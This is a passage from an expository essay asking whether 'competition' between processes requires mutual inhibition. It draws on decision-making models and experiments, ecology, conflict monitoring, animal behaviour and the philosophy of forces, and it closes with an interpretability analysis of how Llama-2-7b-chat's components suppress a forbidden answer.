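With noise, statistical facilitation would let a stronger rival speed up the independent race, and a head start would speed up the three models whose times it leaves unchanged here. Max-minus-next and the leaky competing accumulator change in the same direction in every column, although only the accumulator contains mutual inhibition. These tests can therefore show that people compare accumulated totals, but not that the totals suppress each other.

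### Three studies with patches of light

Teodorescu and Usher ran five experiments, grouped into three studies, with students at Tel Aviv University. In each, participants chose the patch that was brightest, or that flickered fastest, over the whole trial. Brightness varied randomly from one screen refresh to the next, so a single glance was not enough. The experiments mixed easy and hard trials, so participants were unlikely to adjust their caution to the difficulty of each trial.

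| Experiment | Participants | Change | Accuracy | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: four patches | 8 | One rival brighter, two dimmer | 96% to 83% | 1.11 to 1.21 s |
| 1b: four flickering patches | 6 | One rival faster, two slower | 95% to 87% | 1.22 to 1.31 s |
| 2: two patches after a cue | 10, one excluded | Cue points to the wrong patch | 91% to 84% | 0.55 to 0.57 s |
| 3a: two patches | 10 | Rival brighter for the first 100 ms | 94% to 86% | 0.76 to 0.81 s |
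| 3a: two patches | 10 | Both brighter after 100 ms | 94% to 91% | 0.76 to 0.71 s |
| 3b: two patches | 9 | Rival brighter throughout | 88% to 77% | 0.87 to 0.95 s |
| 3b: two patches | 9 | Both brighter after 100 ms | 88% to 89% | 0.87 to 0.82 s |

In Experiment 1a, the target was the brightest patch, with a mean level of 0.4 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. Its three rivals were all at 0.2 on easy trials, and at 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 on hard trials. The total brightness was the same, so normalisation would have left the target's share unchanged. The rivals' average was also the same, so a feedforward model that subtracts this average would have left the target's net input unchanged. Both models therefore predicted, like the independent race, that people would respond faster on hard trials. Instead, people responded a tenth of a second slower.

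None of these models could reproduce the slowdown, even when Teodorescu and Usher fitted them to only two numbers, the difference in response time and the accuracy on hard trials. For feedforward inhibition, however, the failure depends on how the model combines the rivals' inputs. If each accumulator subtracted only its strongest rival's input, the model would also predict slower responses, so the experiment rules out subtracting the average but not feedforward inhibition in general.

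Participants might also have dismissed the two dimmest patches immediately and then normalised the remaining two. To make this less plausible, Experiment 1b replaced the steady patches with brief white flashes. The target flashed about 5.4 times a second in both conditions, while its strongest rival flashed about 1.8 times a second on easy trials and 3 times on hard ones. Normalising the evidence from moment to moment would be difficult because it takes several flashes to estimate a rate. Responses were still slower on hard trials.

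Experiment 2 used expectations to create a head start. Before each trial, participants saw either an arrow pointing to one side, which was correct 75% of the time, or an arrow pointing both ways. The patches had the same average brightness levels throughout. A misleading arrow slowed responses, as expected if a head start lets the wrong accumulator interfere more with the correct one.

This conclusion assumes that the arrow raises only one accumulator's starting level. If a misleading arrow also lowers the correct accumulator's starting level, that accumulator has further to rise, and even an independent race predicts slower responses. Teodorescu and Usher found that versions of this kind fitted the data less well than max-minus-next or the leaky competing accumulator. That is weaker evidence than a prediction in the wrong direction, because it depends on comparing overall fits. They had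 better grounds for rejecting the idea that the arrow changes the rate of accumulation. Misleading arrows delayed the fastest and slowest correct responses by about the same amount, whereas a change of rate would have affected mainly the slowest.

Study 3 created the head start with the stimulus itself. The rival patch was briefly brighter than the target, at 0.5 against 0.4, before dropping to 0.3. Responses slowed, which an independent race cannot explain. Making both patches 1.5 times brighter sped responses up, which a normalised race cannot explain because each patch's share stays the same. Experiment 3b replaced the brief burst with a constant increase in the rival's brightness, in case the switch had confused people, and the pattern was the same. With only two patches, participants had no weak options to dismiss first. Feedforward inhibition can explain both results, because a brighter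 rival subtracts more from the target's input while the brightness lasts.

Together, the five experiments are strong evidence against independent races in this kind of task. The evidence against feedforward inhibition is weaker, because it relies on a particular averaging rule in Study 1 and on an assumption about starting levels in Study 2. The results are not evidence for mutual inhibition over max-minus-next, which fitted Experiment 1a best with the fewest adjustable parameters and fitted Experiment 2 about as well as the leaky competing accumulator. The findings may not apply to every kind of choice. Teodorescu and Usher cite studies of eye movements in which harder choices produced more errors without slower responses, as an independent process would allow.

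### Estimating inhibition from behaviour

Researchers could instead estimate the strength of inhibition by fitting the leaky competing accumulator to someone's choices. They can test this method by simulating choices with known parameter values, fitting the model to the simulated data and checking whether the fit returns the same values. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* cites findings that, in certain kinds of experiment, the fit recovers many of the model's parameters poorly, and warns that conclusions based on their estimated values may be spurious.

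Choices depend mainly on inhibition minus leak, and even the sign of that difference can be hard to recover. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011) showed in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* that leak-dominated and inhibition-dominated processes can produce exactly the same pattern of choices in the linear version of the model.

*Measuring Inhibition Using Evidence Accumulation Models* deals with the problem by removing the leak from the model. Inhibition then recovers well, and the simplified model accurately predicts behaviour in brightness tasks with two or four options and in tasks where automatic and controlled responses conflict. But the estimate depends on the assumption that nothing leaks. Inhibition of 0.5 with no leak changes the difference between two units in the same way as inhibition of 1.5 with a leak of 1. If the real accumulators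 leak, the fitted value may reflect the balance between inhibition and leak more than the strength of inhibition.

### Evidence that changes during a trial

Leak and inhibition are easier to separate if the evidence changes while people watch, because early evidence gets more weight when inhibition exceeds leak, and late evidence gets more when leak exceeds inhibition. Earlier experiments with monkeys had found that brief pulses of motion affected choices more when they came early. The researchers concluded that the monkeys accumulated evidence without leakage until they reached a bound, then ignored the rest. In *Using Time-Varying Evidence to Test Models of Decision Dynamics*, Tsetsos, Gao and colleagues (2012) argued that a leaky competing accumulator with strong inhibition would also favour early evidence.

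Mutual inhibition and subtraction can lead to different predictions when the evidence reverses during a trial. Suppose the dots favour the left for the first half of a trial and the right for the second. In a short trial, the left unit has suppressed the right one by the time the evidence reverses, and the right unit has too little time to recover. In a long trial, the right unit reaches the floor at zero well before the reversal, while leakage stops the left unit from rising further. The left unit's lead is therefore about the same as in the short trial, but the right unit has much longer to overtake it. With moderately strong inhibition, the leaky competing accumulator favours early evidence in short trials and late evidence in long ones. A bounded diffusion model cannot make this switch, and neither can the leaky competing accumulator without its floor.

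Tsetsos and colleagues tested three people who had to answer within 300 milliseconds of a signal, and all three gave more weight to early evidence. In an experiment where some trials had motion in only the first or second half, the two models fitted two of the participants equally well. The leaky competing accumulator fitted the third much better, because that person's preference for early evidence faded as trials became longer. Seven more people did a version that gave them a full second to respond. The average advantage of early over late evidence was 11 percentage points with the 300-millisecond limit and 2 points with the one-second limit. One of the seven switched clearly from favouring early evidence to favouring late evidence. In total, two of the ten participants showed the pattern that distinguishes the models.

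Those two participants are evidence against one particular diffusion model. Jiaxiang Zhang's review *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (2012) explains that diffusion can favour late evidence if its bounds reflect the running total back instead of ending the decision, because each reflection loses some of the evidence already accumulated. *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* describes a diffusion model with feedforward inhibition, a bound that ends the decision, and a reflecting floor at zero. A comparison with that model would test more strictly whether the switch requires mutual inhibition.

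Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether accumulated evidence leaks. *Evidence against perfect integration of sensory information during perceptual decision making* found that when people slowed their decisions, late pulses of motion affected their response times but early ones no longer did, which suggests a strong leak. *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* (2026) presented two pulses separated by a gap and found that accuracy did not generally fall as the gap grew. People did better when the stronger pulse came first, but a single bounded accumulator with no leak or competing accumulator reproduced this advantage, so a preference for early evidence does not by itself indicate mutual inhibition.

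### Equal evidence for every option

People often respond faster when two competing options are both strong, even if the difference between them stays the same. Kvam considers this inconclusive evidence against pure subtraction, because a diffusion model can produce the same effect if stronger stimuli also bring more noise. An independent race also predicts faster responses, since both accumulators receive more input, so the effect wouldn't single out mutual inhibition even if it ruled out subtraction.

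*A comparison between mechanisms of multi-alternative perceptual decision making* (Ditterich, 2010) examined the same issue with three options. People watched dots moving in three directions at once and had to report the strongest motion. When all three motions were equally strong, they could only guess, but they guessed faster when the motions were stronger. In Ditterich's feedforward model, each accumulator receives its own input minus half of each rival's. Three equal inputs therefore cancel on average, so the model can explain the faster guesses only if the inputs fluctuate more when motion is stronger. His feedback model, a leaky competing accumulator, doesn't need larger fluctuations because stronger motion drives every accumulator harder.

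Ditterich fitted each model to the average response times and then checked how well it predicted people's choices. The feedforward model with a slight leak predicted 87% of the choice frequencies to within their margins of error. The feedback model predicted 65% when its noise grew with the signal and 74% when its noise was fixed. He concluded that the behaviour was consistent with both kinds of inhibition. The feedforward model also worked with very different amounts of leakage, whether the accumulated evidence faded over about 50 milliseconds or 700.

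The models differ much more in the neural activity they predict. Feedforward inhibition predicts that the runner-up's activity will keep falling as the winning accumulator approaches the threshold, while feedback inhibition predicts that it will tend to level off at a height that depends on the stimulus. The timing of individual spikes might also distinguish the models. Under feedforward inhibition, the same sensory signal excites one population and inhibits its rivals, so neurons in competing populations should fire together less often than chance. A shared inhibitory signal, as in some feedback models, would make them fire together more often. Researchers could look for these differences in recordings without disturbing the decision, but a correlation between two populations would not show that either suppresses the other.

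### Silencing parts of the brain

The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct eye movements and probably contributes to perceptual decisions. In one experiment, researchers silenced part of it in monkeys by injecting muscimol, a drug that mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA. The monkeys then chose targets in the affected part of the visual field less often, and were slower when they chose them correctly. An earlier analysis with a diffusion model attributed these changes to slower accumulation of evidence.

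Basso, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Inactivation of superior colliculus neurons affects interactive competition*, refitted the data with diffusion, race and leaky competing accumulator models. They let the injection change the strength of the evidence, the threshold, the leak or the inhibition. Whichever they varied, the leaky competing accumulator fitted more sessions than either other model. They took this as further evidence that competition between accumulators plays a key role.

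The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing model fits to choices and response times. In the two best versions of the model, the drug weakened the evidence or strengthened the leak, but did not change inhibition. Even that distinction is uncertain because leak and inhibition are hard to estimate separately. The analysis also did not test for influence in either direction, because it did not measure whether silencing one population made its rival more active. Weakening one side would reduce choices in its favour even if the two sides opposed each other only by subtraction.

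*Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (2015) reports a similar analysis in rats choosing based on a series of clicks. Silencing a frontal area in both hemispheres shortened the period over which the rats accumulated evidence. In the two-unit model, either a stronger leak or weaker inhibition could cause this. Here too, the analysis tested neither direction of influence. Silencing both sides at once could not have done so, because it leaves neither side intact to show a rise in activity.

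A more direct approach would be to run the release test in both directions while evidence is still arriving, keeping the sensory signals to both populations the same. This would distinguish max-minus-next from the leaky competing accumulator, which Teodorescu and Usher's experiments could not do. If the rivals inhibit each other, silencing either one should make the other's activity rise faster. In max-minus-next, the remaining total would keep growing at the same rate, though the animal might respond sooner because the gap between the totals had widened.

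## Does the word "competition" require mutual inhibition?

A release test can show whether two processes suppress each other, but not whether processes that merely oppose each other also count as competitors. That depends on what people use the word "competition" for, and psychologists, ecologists, animal behaviour researchers and neuroscientists have differed on which processes it covers.

### Opposed forces and single prizes

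The psychologist Kurt Lewin, in *A Dynamic Theory of Personality* (1935), defined conflict as a situation in which forces of roughly equal strength push a person in opposite directions at the same time. He used "force" to mean the direction and strength of a person's tendency to change at a given point, as the encyclopedia entry *Field Theory* explains. Lewin did not require either force to weaken the other. Because the forces must be roughly equal, opposing forces of 10 and 1 would not amount to a conflict.

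Neal Miller held that conflict arises when incompatible responses compete, and he made this idea quantitative in *Experimental Studies of Conflict* (1944). He assumed that an animal's tendencies to approach a goal and to avoid a feared place both grow as it gets nearer, but that avoidance grows faster. The stronger tendency at any point determines what the animal does. Suppose a rat has received both food and shocks at one end of a runway, and that *x* metres from that end its approach tendency is 6 − 0.5*x* and its avoidance tendency is 10 − 1.5*x*. At 6 metres, approach is 3 and avoidance is 1, so the rat advances. At 2 metres, approach is 5 and avoidance is 7, so it retreats. It ends up hovering at 4 metres, where both tendencies equal 4.

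Conflicts between two attractive goals work out differently. Suppose the rat is midway between two dishes of food 10 metres apart, and the pull of each dish is 10 minus its distance in metres. Both pulls are then 5. If the rat moves a metre to the left, the left dish pulls with 6 and the right one with 4, so the rat keeps going left. If the dishes instead repel the rat by the same rule, then after a metre to the left, the left dish pushes with 6 and the right one with 4, which sends the rat back to the middle. Miller's model therefore predicts that people and animals will find it harder to get out of a conflict between two things they want to avoid than one between two things they want.

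*Miller (1944) revisited* (Boyd, Robinson and Fetterman, 2011) tested this prediction with 291 people in three experiments. Participants had to approach desirable stimuli or avoid undesirable ones when neither direction was objectively correct. Their movements were slower in the avoidance conflicts.

Miller's model is plain subtraction as long as the rat stays put. If an experimenter holds the rat in a harness midway between the two dishes of food and removes one dish, the pull of the other stays at 5. A free rat would run to the remaining dish, and the pull would rise to 10. Each pull had kept the other weak by keeping the rat away from the other dish, much as the molecular motors affected each other through their shared cargo. With two repellent dishes, removing one lets the rat flee from the other, whose push then fades, so each push had kept the other strong. Subtraction therefore produces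 mutual suppression between attractive dishes and mutual support between repellent ones, and Miller counted both cases as conflicts.

Later research in this tradition often holds that something other than the rivals does the suppressing. *Attracted by rewards* (Wirth et al.) describes a common assumption that a separate capacity for control resolves the conflict by replacing an impulsive tendency with an action that serves the person's priorities.

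Runners in separate lanes are a harder case for the view that competition requires suppression. They compete because only one can win, even if no runner can affect another's speed. Race models of choice have the same structure. But the runners don't quite fit the weaker criterion either, since their efforts never add up to a shared output.

### Rivals that share a food supply

Ecologists distinguish two kinds of competition. In interference competition, organisms hinder each other directly, as when a fast-growing barnacle smothers a slower one or pries it off the rock. In exploitation competition, they only use up a resource they both need, and may never meet.

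Depletion harms a rival because how much each animal eats depends on how much the others have eaten. Imagine a pond that gains 12 grams of algae a day and loses 1 gram a day for every gram present. Each snail eats a tenth of a gram a day for every gram present. With ten red snails, the algae settle at 6 grams, because natural losses and grazing then remove 6 grams a day each, and every snail eats 0.6 grams a day. If ten brown snails with the same appetite join them, the algae fall to 4 grams and every snail eats 0.4 grams a day. If a red snail needs 0.5 grams a day to survive and replace itself, the red population, which had been growing, now shrinks.

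Exploitation therefore meets all four conditions for mutual inhibition. Each population has its own size, more snails of either colour mean fewer of the other, the influence runs both ways, and a population that shrinks eats less and so does less harm. If the brown snails can manage on 0.45 grams a day, they keep multiplying until only 4.5 grams of algae are left, and the red snails die out. Exploitation lacks only direct contact. The populations suppress each other through the algae, as the two groups in Wang's network did through the shared inhibitory pool. Exploitation therefore doesn't support the view that competition can occur without suppression, although people who hold that view often use ecology as an example.

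James Brown and Diane Davidson ran a release test on such a pair in the Arizona desert, where ants and rodents eat many of the same seeds. *Competition between Seed-Eating Rodents and Ants in Desert Ecosystems* (1977) reports that keeping rodents out of some plots raised the number of ant colonies by 71%, and removing ants from others raised the number of rodents by 18%. The ants later declined in the plots without rodents, because plants with large seeds gradually crowded out the small-seeded ones that the ants depended on. Two populations that suppress each other at first can evidently help each other over a longer period.

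Ecologists also don't treat mutual suppression as enough. Two prey species that share a predator can reduce each other's numbers, because an increase in either one supports more predators, which then eat more of both. Robert Holt named this "apparent competition" in 1977. Removing either prey species can let the other increase, but ecologists add the qualifier because the two are not using up anything that both need. They require both harm and something scarce to compete for before they call a process competition in the ordinary sense.

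### Conflict as joint activity

Research on how people notice that a task needs more effort gives the clearest mathematical statement of the stronger criterion. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that part of the brain monitors the level of conflict and signals the need for more control when it is high. They linked this function to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

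Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. When the word "red" appears in green ink, people respond more slowly, because reading is so automatic that it interferes with naming the colour. The computer model that Botvinick and colleagues used has one unit for each response, and the response units inhibit each other. They defined conflict in such models as the simultaneous activation of mutually inhibiting units and measured it with a formula that the physicist John Hopfield had introduced for the energy of a network:

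conflict = −Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the activities of two units, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection between them, which is negative for inhibitory connections. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) note that with two response units, the expression reduces to the product of their activities, scaled by the strength of the inhibition between them. The product is zero if only one unit is active and largest when both are fully active.

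In the simulated Stroop task, conflict was higher when the word and ink color disagreed, which matches the pattern of activity in brain scans. The model also predicted more conflict when people focused less strictly on the ink color. To test this, the researchers made mismatched words rare, which leads people to relax their focus. Activity in the anterior cingulate was higher on the mismatched trials, as predicted.

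According to this formula, two units with no inhibitory connection have no conflict, however strongly they favour different answers. The formula is weaker support for the stronger criterion in this field than it seems, because Botvinick and colleagues began with a broader definition, the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. They included inhibitory connections because these particular models represent incompatibility that way. The Stroop model was a revision of an earlier one in which activity flowed only forward, and they cited its new recurrent connections as a reason it suited their measure. Mutual inhibition was needed for the conflict score but had not been needed for the slowdown in naming colours.

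Botvinick and colleagues also considered a measure by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne that doesn't use inhibitory weights. Berlyne had argued that a measure of conflict should increase with the number of competing responses and with their activation, and should be highest when the responses are equally active. His measure multiplied the average activation by the entropy, which is largest when activity is spread evenly. Botvinick and colleagues preferred Hopfield's formula partly because entropy requires turning activities into probabilities, which takes extra assumptions.

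*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* points out that two units with activities of 0.3 each get the same score as a pair with activities of 0.1 and 0.9, since both products are 0.09. But only the second pair has a clear favourite. Berlyne's measure separates them. If we turn activities into probabilities by dividing each by the total, it gives 0.30 for the even pair and about 0.23 for the uneven one. It would give the same values for the same activities if the units had no effect on each other.

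Conflict in this sense also differs from suppression. The conflict score is positive only while the loser remains active, so it measures a contest that is still undecided. It falls to zero once a winner-take-all decision has reduced the loser's activity to zero. Yeung and colleagues used this property to explain an electrical signal that appears in the brain just after people make a mistake. In their model, a hasty error leaves the wrong response active while further processing activates the right one, and conflict peaks about 80 milliseconds after the difference between correct and wrong responses emerges. After a correct response, the winner suppresses its rival and little conflict remains.

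### Taking over and being let go

Students of animal behaviour began using the word "competition" when they asked why an animal switches from one activity to another. David McFarland, in *Mechanisms of Behavioural Disinhibition* (1969), distinguished two explanations. An activity may take over because its tendency has grown stronger than that of the current one, which he called competition. Or the current activity may stop for some other reason and release one it had been inhibiting, which he called disinhibition.

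To tell competition from disinhibition, an experimenter can strengthen the waiting activity and check whether the switch comes sooner. Suppose a bird's tendency to feed starts at 10 and drops by 1 each minute, while its tendency to preen stays at 4. Under competition, preening takes over after six minutes. If the experimenter dirties the bird's feathers and the tendency to preen rises to 6, the switch comes after four minutes. Under disinhibition, if feeding always ends after eight minutes, preening begins then whether the feathers are clean or dirty.

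McFarland's distinction favours the stronger criterion on one point. In disinhibition, feeding suppresses preening but preening does not affect when feeding ends, and he did not call this one-way suppression competition. But a process can pass his test without mutual inhibition. A bird that compared two independent tendencies and acted on the larger would also switch to preening sooner if its feathers were dirty. The test shows that the waiting activity can displace the current one, but not that it weakens the tendency to perform the current one.

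It is also difficult to carry out well. *Motivational Models of Courtship in Male Threespine Sticklebacks (Gasterosteus Aculeatus)* re-examined earlier experiments on switching and found theoretical and methodological problems, which it tried to correct by interrupting 18 male fish as they alternated between courting females and tending a nest. It compared competition with random switching and with time-sharing, in which a dominant activity determines when another can occur.

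Delays in starting an activity are also hard to interpret. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* reports that fruit flies with competing drives were slower to begin feeding or courting. Flies covered in dust mostly groomed first, but the dust was touching them from the outset, while they still had to encounter food and a female. Grooming may therefore have come first because it could start sooner, not necessarily because it had priority.

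Some researchers use "competition" simply because an animal can't do everything at once. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* explains that for one behaviour to increase in rate or duration, others have to decrease. This is true because time is limited, and it doesn't imply that one behaviour suppresses another. The same article describes rats that received food at fixed intervals and developed a habit of drinking in between. They began pressing the lever for food later than rats without the habit when the interval was 15 or 30 seconds, but earlier when it was 60 seconds, even though drinking and pressing had to share the time at all three intervals.

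In nervous systems, McFarland's two explanations can be parts of one mechanism. *Competitive Disinhibition Mediates Behavioral Choice and Sequences in Drosophila* traced the circuit with which a fruit fly larva chooses between startling and exploring when something disturbs it. Inhibitory neurons in the circuit inhibit each other, so when one becomes more active than its rival, it also releases whatever the rival had been suppressing. This release, called disinhibition, is how the competition works.

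Research on attention comes closest to making suppression part of the meaning of "competition". In *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (1995), Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed the theory of biased competition, in which objects in view compete for representation in the brain and attention biases the outcome. Their evidence included recordings from visual neurons that respond to a fairly large region of the scene. Suppose one object alone makes such a neuron fire 40 times a second, and another alone makes it fire 10 times. Shown together, they make it fire at a rate in between, perhaps 25 times a second, rather than at the sum of 50. The objects' roles are reversed for a neuron that prefers the second object, so each object weakens the response of neurons that prefer the other. If the animal attends to one object, the neuron responds more as it would to that object alone.

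This is more than additive opposition, but it needn't be mutual inhibition, because a weighted average gives the same numbers. With equal weights, rates of 40 and 10 average 25, and tripling the weight of the attended object gives 32.5. Such an average is a form of normalisation and requires no back-and-forth between the rivals. The same doubt applies to *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, in which people took longer to start reaching when they had two targets to choose from, but found it easier to stop. The study interprets this as a sign that potential actions weaken each other's neural activation. But each action's activation would also be weaker if the brain divided a limited amount between them.

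Neuroscientists commonly distinguish one-way suppression from competition. *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes* contrasts direct inhibition, such as deliberately pushing away an intrusive thought, with the competitive inhibition that results when attention favours one input over its rivals. Damage to prefrontal areas can impair direct inhibition while largely sparing the competitive kind. But neuroscientists tend to define competition in general by its outcome. *Mechanisms of competitive selection* separates feedforward from feedback inhibition, yet it defines competitive selection as turning several competing inputs and internal states into a single choice, which a circuit without any feedback inhibition could do.

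### Is every subtraction a competition?

Established usage, then, does not require mutual inhibition. Someone who favours the stronger criterion can still argue that the weaker one is too easy to satisfy. If opposed terms in a sum are enough, any weighted sum with mixed signs contains a competition. An estate agent's formula might add money for floor area and subtract money for distance from the station, but nobody thinks the two compete. We can also split any number into opposed terms in many ways. A net result of 1 is both 2 minus 1 and 101 minus 100, so how strong the competition seemed would depend on which split we chose.

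The obvious reply is to require that the terms come from separately identifiable processes, each of which someone could measure or alter independently of the sum. This rules out arbitrary splits. The two people on the rope pull with forces of 2 and 1, not 101 and 100, even though both pairs have the same difference. The requirement also matches the first condition for mutual inhibition, so both sides can accept it.

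But this criterion doesn't exclude enough. Floor area and distance from the station can be measured separately, and a builder can change one without the other. Mill's stream and drain are also separate processes, but it would be odd to call them competitors for the water level. We get closer to ordinary usage if we add Miller's idea of incompatible responses and require that each process, left alone, would lead to an outcome that rules out the other's. Two memories that support different answers to the same question meet this requirement, and so do the runners.

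Some cases still count against the stronger criterion. If a room has a heater set to 24 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18, most people would say that the two are fighting each other. But if someone switches off the air conditioner, the room warms up and the heater has less to do. Each machine makes the other work harder, which is the opposite of mutual inhibition, even though the two are clearly at odds.

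### If the choices are the same, does the mechanism matter?

A defender of the weaker criterion can point to formal results showing that mutual inhibition, with the right settings, can produce the same choices as plain subtraction. On this view, whether the rivals suppress each other is a detail of implementation, just as two calculators can give the same answers with different circuits.

In the stop-signal task, for example, people prepare a movement and sometimes receive a signal to cancel it. *Inhibitory control in mind and brain* describes how a race between a "go" process and a "stop" process with independent finishing times accounts for performance. Yet brain recordings show that the neurons behind the two processes interact. The paper explains both findings with a network in which the stop unit has little effect on the go unit for most of the race, then inhibits it strongly near the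 end. The race model therefore gives a good account of when people manage to stop, but it misdescribes the mechanism by leaving out this inhibition.

The two designs differ under intervention. In an independent race, the stop process wins by finishing first and does not change the pace of the go process. In the interactive network, the go unit's activity drops when the stop unit becomes active, and silencing the stop unit would prevent the drop. This difference matters for predicting the effects of a lesion, a drug, or the removal of rodents from a desert, because we then need to know the mechanism. If the only purpose is to predict choices, a defender of equivalence may fairly answer that any two implementations differ internally.

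The designs can also respond differently when the inputs change after a choice has formed. Take the winner-take-all pair from earlier, settled at 4 and 0, and raise unit 2's input from 1 to 3 while unit 1's stays at 2. Without noise, unit 2 never recovers, because it would need an input above 6. A device that kept a running total of the difference between the inputs would start with a lead of 4 for the first option, lose 1 per unit of time and favour the second option after four units of time. An observer could tell these two apart from their final choices alone. The exact equivalence holds only for balanced units that stay above their floor.

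### Are opposed contributions real?

The weaker criterion counts two contributions to one output as rivals. A more philosophical difficulty is that perhaps only the output is real, and the contributions are ways of calculating it. Philosophers of physics have debated whether this is true of the forces that Mill used as his model.

Mill held that when a body is driven both north and east, each force has its full effect. Nancy Cartwright disagreed in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), replying that a body travelling northeast has not travelled due north or due east. She argued that the addition of forces happens in our calculations, not in nature. If she is right, two people who pull a ring in opposite directions with forces of 2 and 1 exert a single force of size 1 on it, and there is no contest between forces at the ring.

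Jessica Wilson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Causal Argument against Component Forces* (2009). If the component forces and the net force both cause the ring to accelerate, the acceleration has more causes than are needed to produce it. She thought the best way to avoid this double counting was to reject the component forces.

Olivier Massin defended component forces in *The Composition of Forces* (2017). On his account, component forces can prevent each other from accelerating a body, and the net force is just the part of them that is not prevented, so nothing is counted twice. If a ring is pulled with a force of 2 one way and 1 the other, the weaker pull and an equal part of the stronger one prevent each other from having any effect, and the remaining 1 moves the ring. This contradicts Mill's claim that one cause never frustrates another. It also gives the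 weaker criterion a kind of rivalry, because each force blocks some of the other's effect without reducing the other force.

The use of the word "competition" depends less on this debate than it seems to. Spring balances in the two cords would read 2 and 1 while the ring moved, and each person's muscles would be working accordingly. A follower of Cartwright can accept this and deny only that two separate forces act on the ring. The rivals are the people, and nobody doubts that there are two of them. The sceptical argument is a serious problem when the only evidence for two rivals is that somebody has split an output into a positive and a negative part. Claims of mutual inhibition face a similar problem, as the two leaking buckets showed, because they too depend on someone having picked out the right parts.

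### Two kinds of competition

None of the three arguments shows that one criterion is correct and the other mistaken. The two criteria seem to pick out different kinds of competition, much as ecologists distinguish exploitation from interference. One could call it competition over an output when separate processes favour incompatible results, and competition by suppression when they also weaken each other.

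Ecologists lose little by using one word for both of their kinds of competition, because rivals harm each other in both, and removing one should help the other, at least for a time. Competition over an output gives no reason to expect this. People who use the word in this wider sense can't assume that a rival grows more active when its opponent disappears, that an early lead becomes entrenched, or that a settled winner is hard to dislodge. Those predictions come with suppression, so without it they would have to establish each one separately. They also have to show that the processes exist apart from the sum, which takes more than listing positive and negative terms.

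Those who prefer to require mutual inhibition must either accept the wider usage as legitimate or deny that runners in separate lanes compete, and perhaps also that attention involves competition, if normalisation turns out to explain it. They would also need a further condition to exclude two prey species that suppress each other only by feeding the same predator.

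## Do opposed contributions to a transformer's output do more than add?

Opposed contributions are easy to look for in a transformer because the last steps of its computation are simple. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, write them out for the last position in the text as

probabilities of the next token = softmax(*W* · norm(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ))

Here each *r* is what one component adds to the residual stream, norm is the final rescaling step, and *W* is the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model Meta released in 2023, has 1,057 such components: 32 attention heads in each of 32 layers, one MLP per layer, and the original token vector.

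The outputs inside the inner brackets only add. If opposed contributions do more than that at this stage, it must be because of the rescaling or the softmax, which both divide by a total.

### Reading off a component's push

Researchers measure how far a component pushes a token's logit up or down by multiplying the component's output by that token's row of the unembedding. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the unembedding rows were (1, 0.5) for "Apple" and (0, 1) for "Google". A head that writes (1, −2) adds 0 to the logit of "Apple" and −2 to that of "Google". A second head that writes (0, 3) adds 1.5 to "Apple" and 3 to "Google". Together they write (1, 1), which gives logits of 1.5 and 1, the sums of the separate pushes.

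The first head gives "Apple" an advantage of 2 without changing that token's logit. Only differences between logits affect the output probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their total. Ortu and colleagues therefore used a logit difference as their main measure.

This method leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 3 may add nothing to the logit of "Apple" and still supply information that a head in layer 20 needs to raise that logit, so removing the layer 3 head changes the answer. The additive split also holds only if the rescaling factor stays fixed, and it assumes that a component writes in a form the unembedding can decode. That assumption is less safe in early layers, and Ortu and colleagues warn that logits read from those layers sometimes misrepresent which tokens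 matter.

### Suppressing a forbidden answer

In one of the first detailed studies of opposed contributions to a model's output, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat two conflicting instructions: to answer truthfully and never to say a certain word. The model then completed sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". One version forbade the correct answer, "California", and another forbade a wrong one, "Florida". Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds about a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

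To find the components responsible, the researchers started from the run in which a wrong answer was forbidden and replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the run in which the correct answer was forbidden. They kept all other outputs fixed and recomputed only the final steps. They then ranked the components by the size of this effect and replaced them cumulatively. The top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) were enough to reproduce the full suppression. In two larger versions of the model, it took 36 and 34. The strongest head alone cut the odds by a factor of only about 2.3. Components at the bottom of the ranking had the opposite effect, and also replacing them sharply weakened the suppression.

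The procedure excludes, by design, any effect of one component on another. The replacement outputs came from a complete run, in which earlier components had influenced later ones, so they already reflected any suppression between components. The result shows that 35 direct contributions to the output can account for the behaviour, but not whether any of the components that made them also weakened those that favoured the correct answer.

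The replacement answers are also what we would expect from subtraction. If the model's usual ranking was "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", it reliably answered "Tennis" once "Football" was forbidden. The suppressing heads lowered the scores of the correct answer and its near-duplicates, so the next-ranked token came out on top without needing a higher score than before.

The second rival is harder to identify. One of the suppressing heads tended to attend to "California" even when that word was allowed. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed the sentence correctly with 96.3% probability. Describing the model as an assistant "from California" lowered that probability to 17.7%, and undoing the change in the top suppressing head alone raised it to 37.3%. These heads can suppress a correct answer that the instructions permit, so their activity is a poor measure of how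 strongly the model is following the instruction.

### Facts against context

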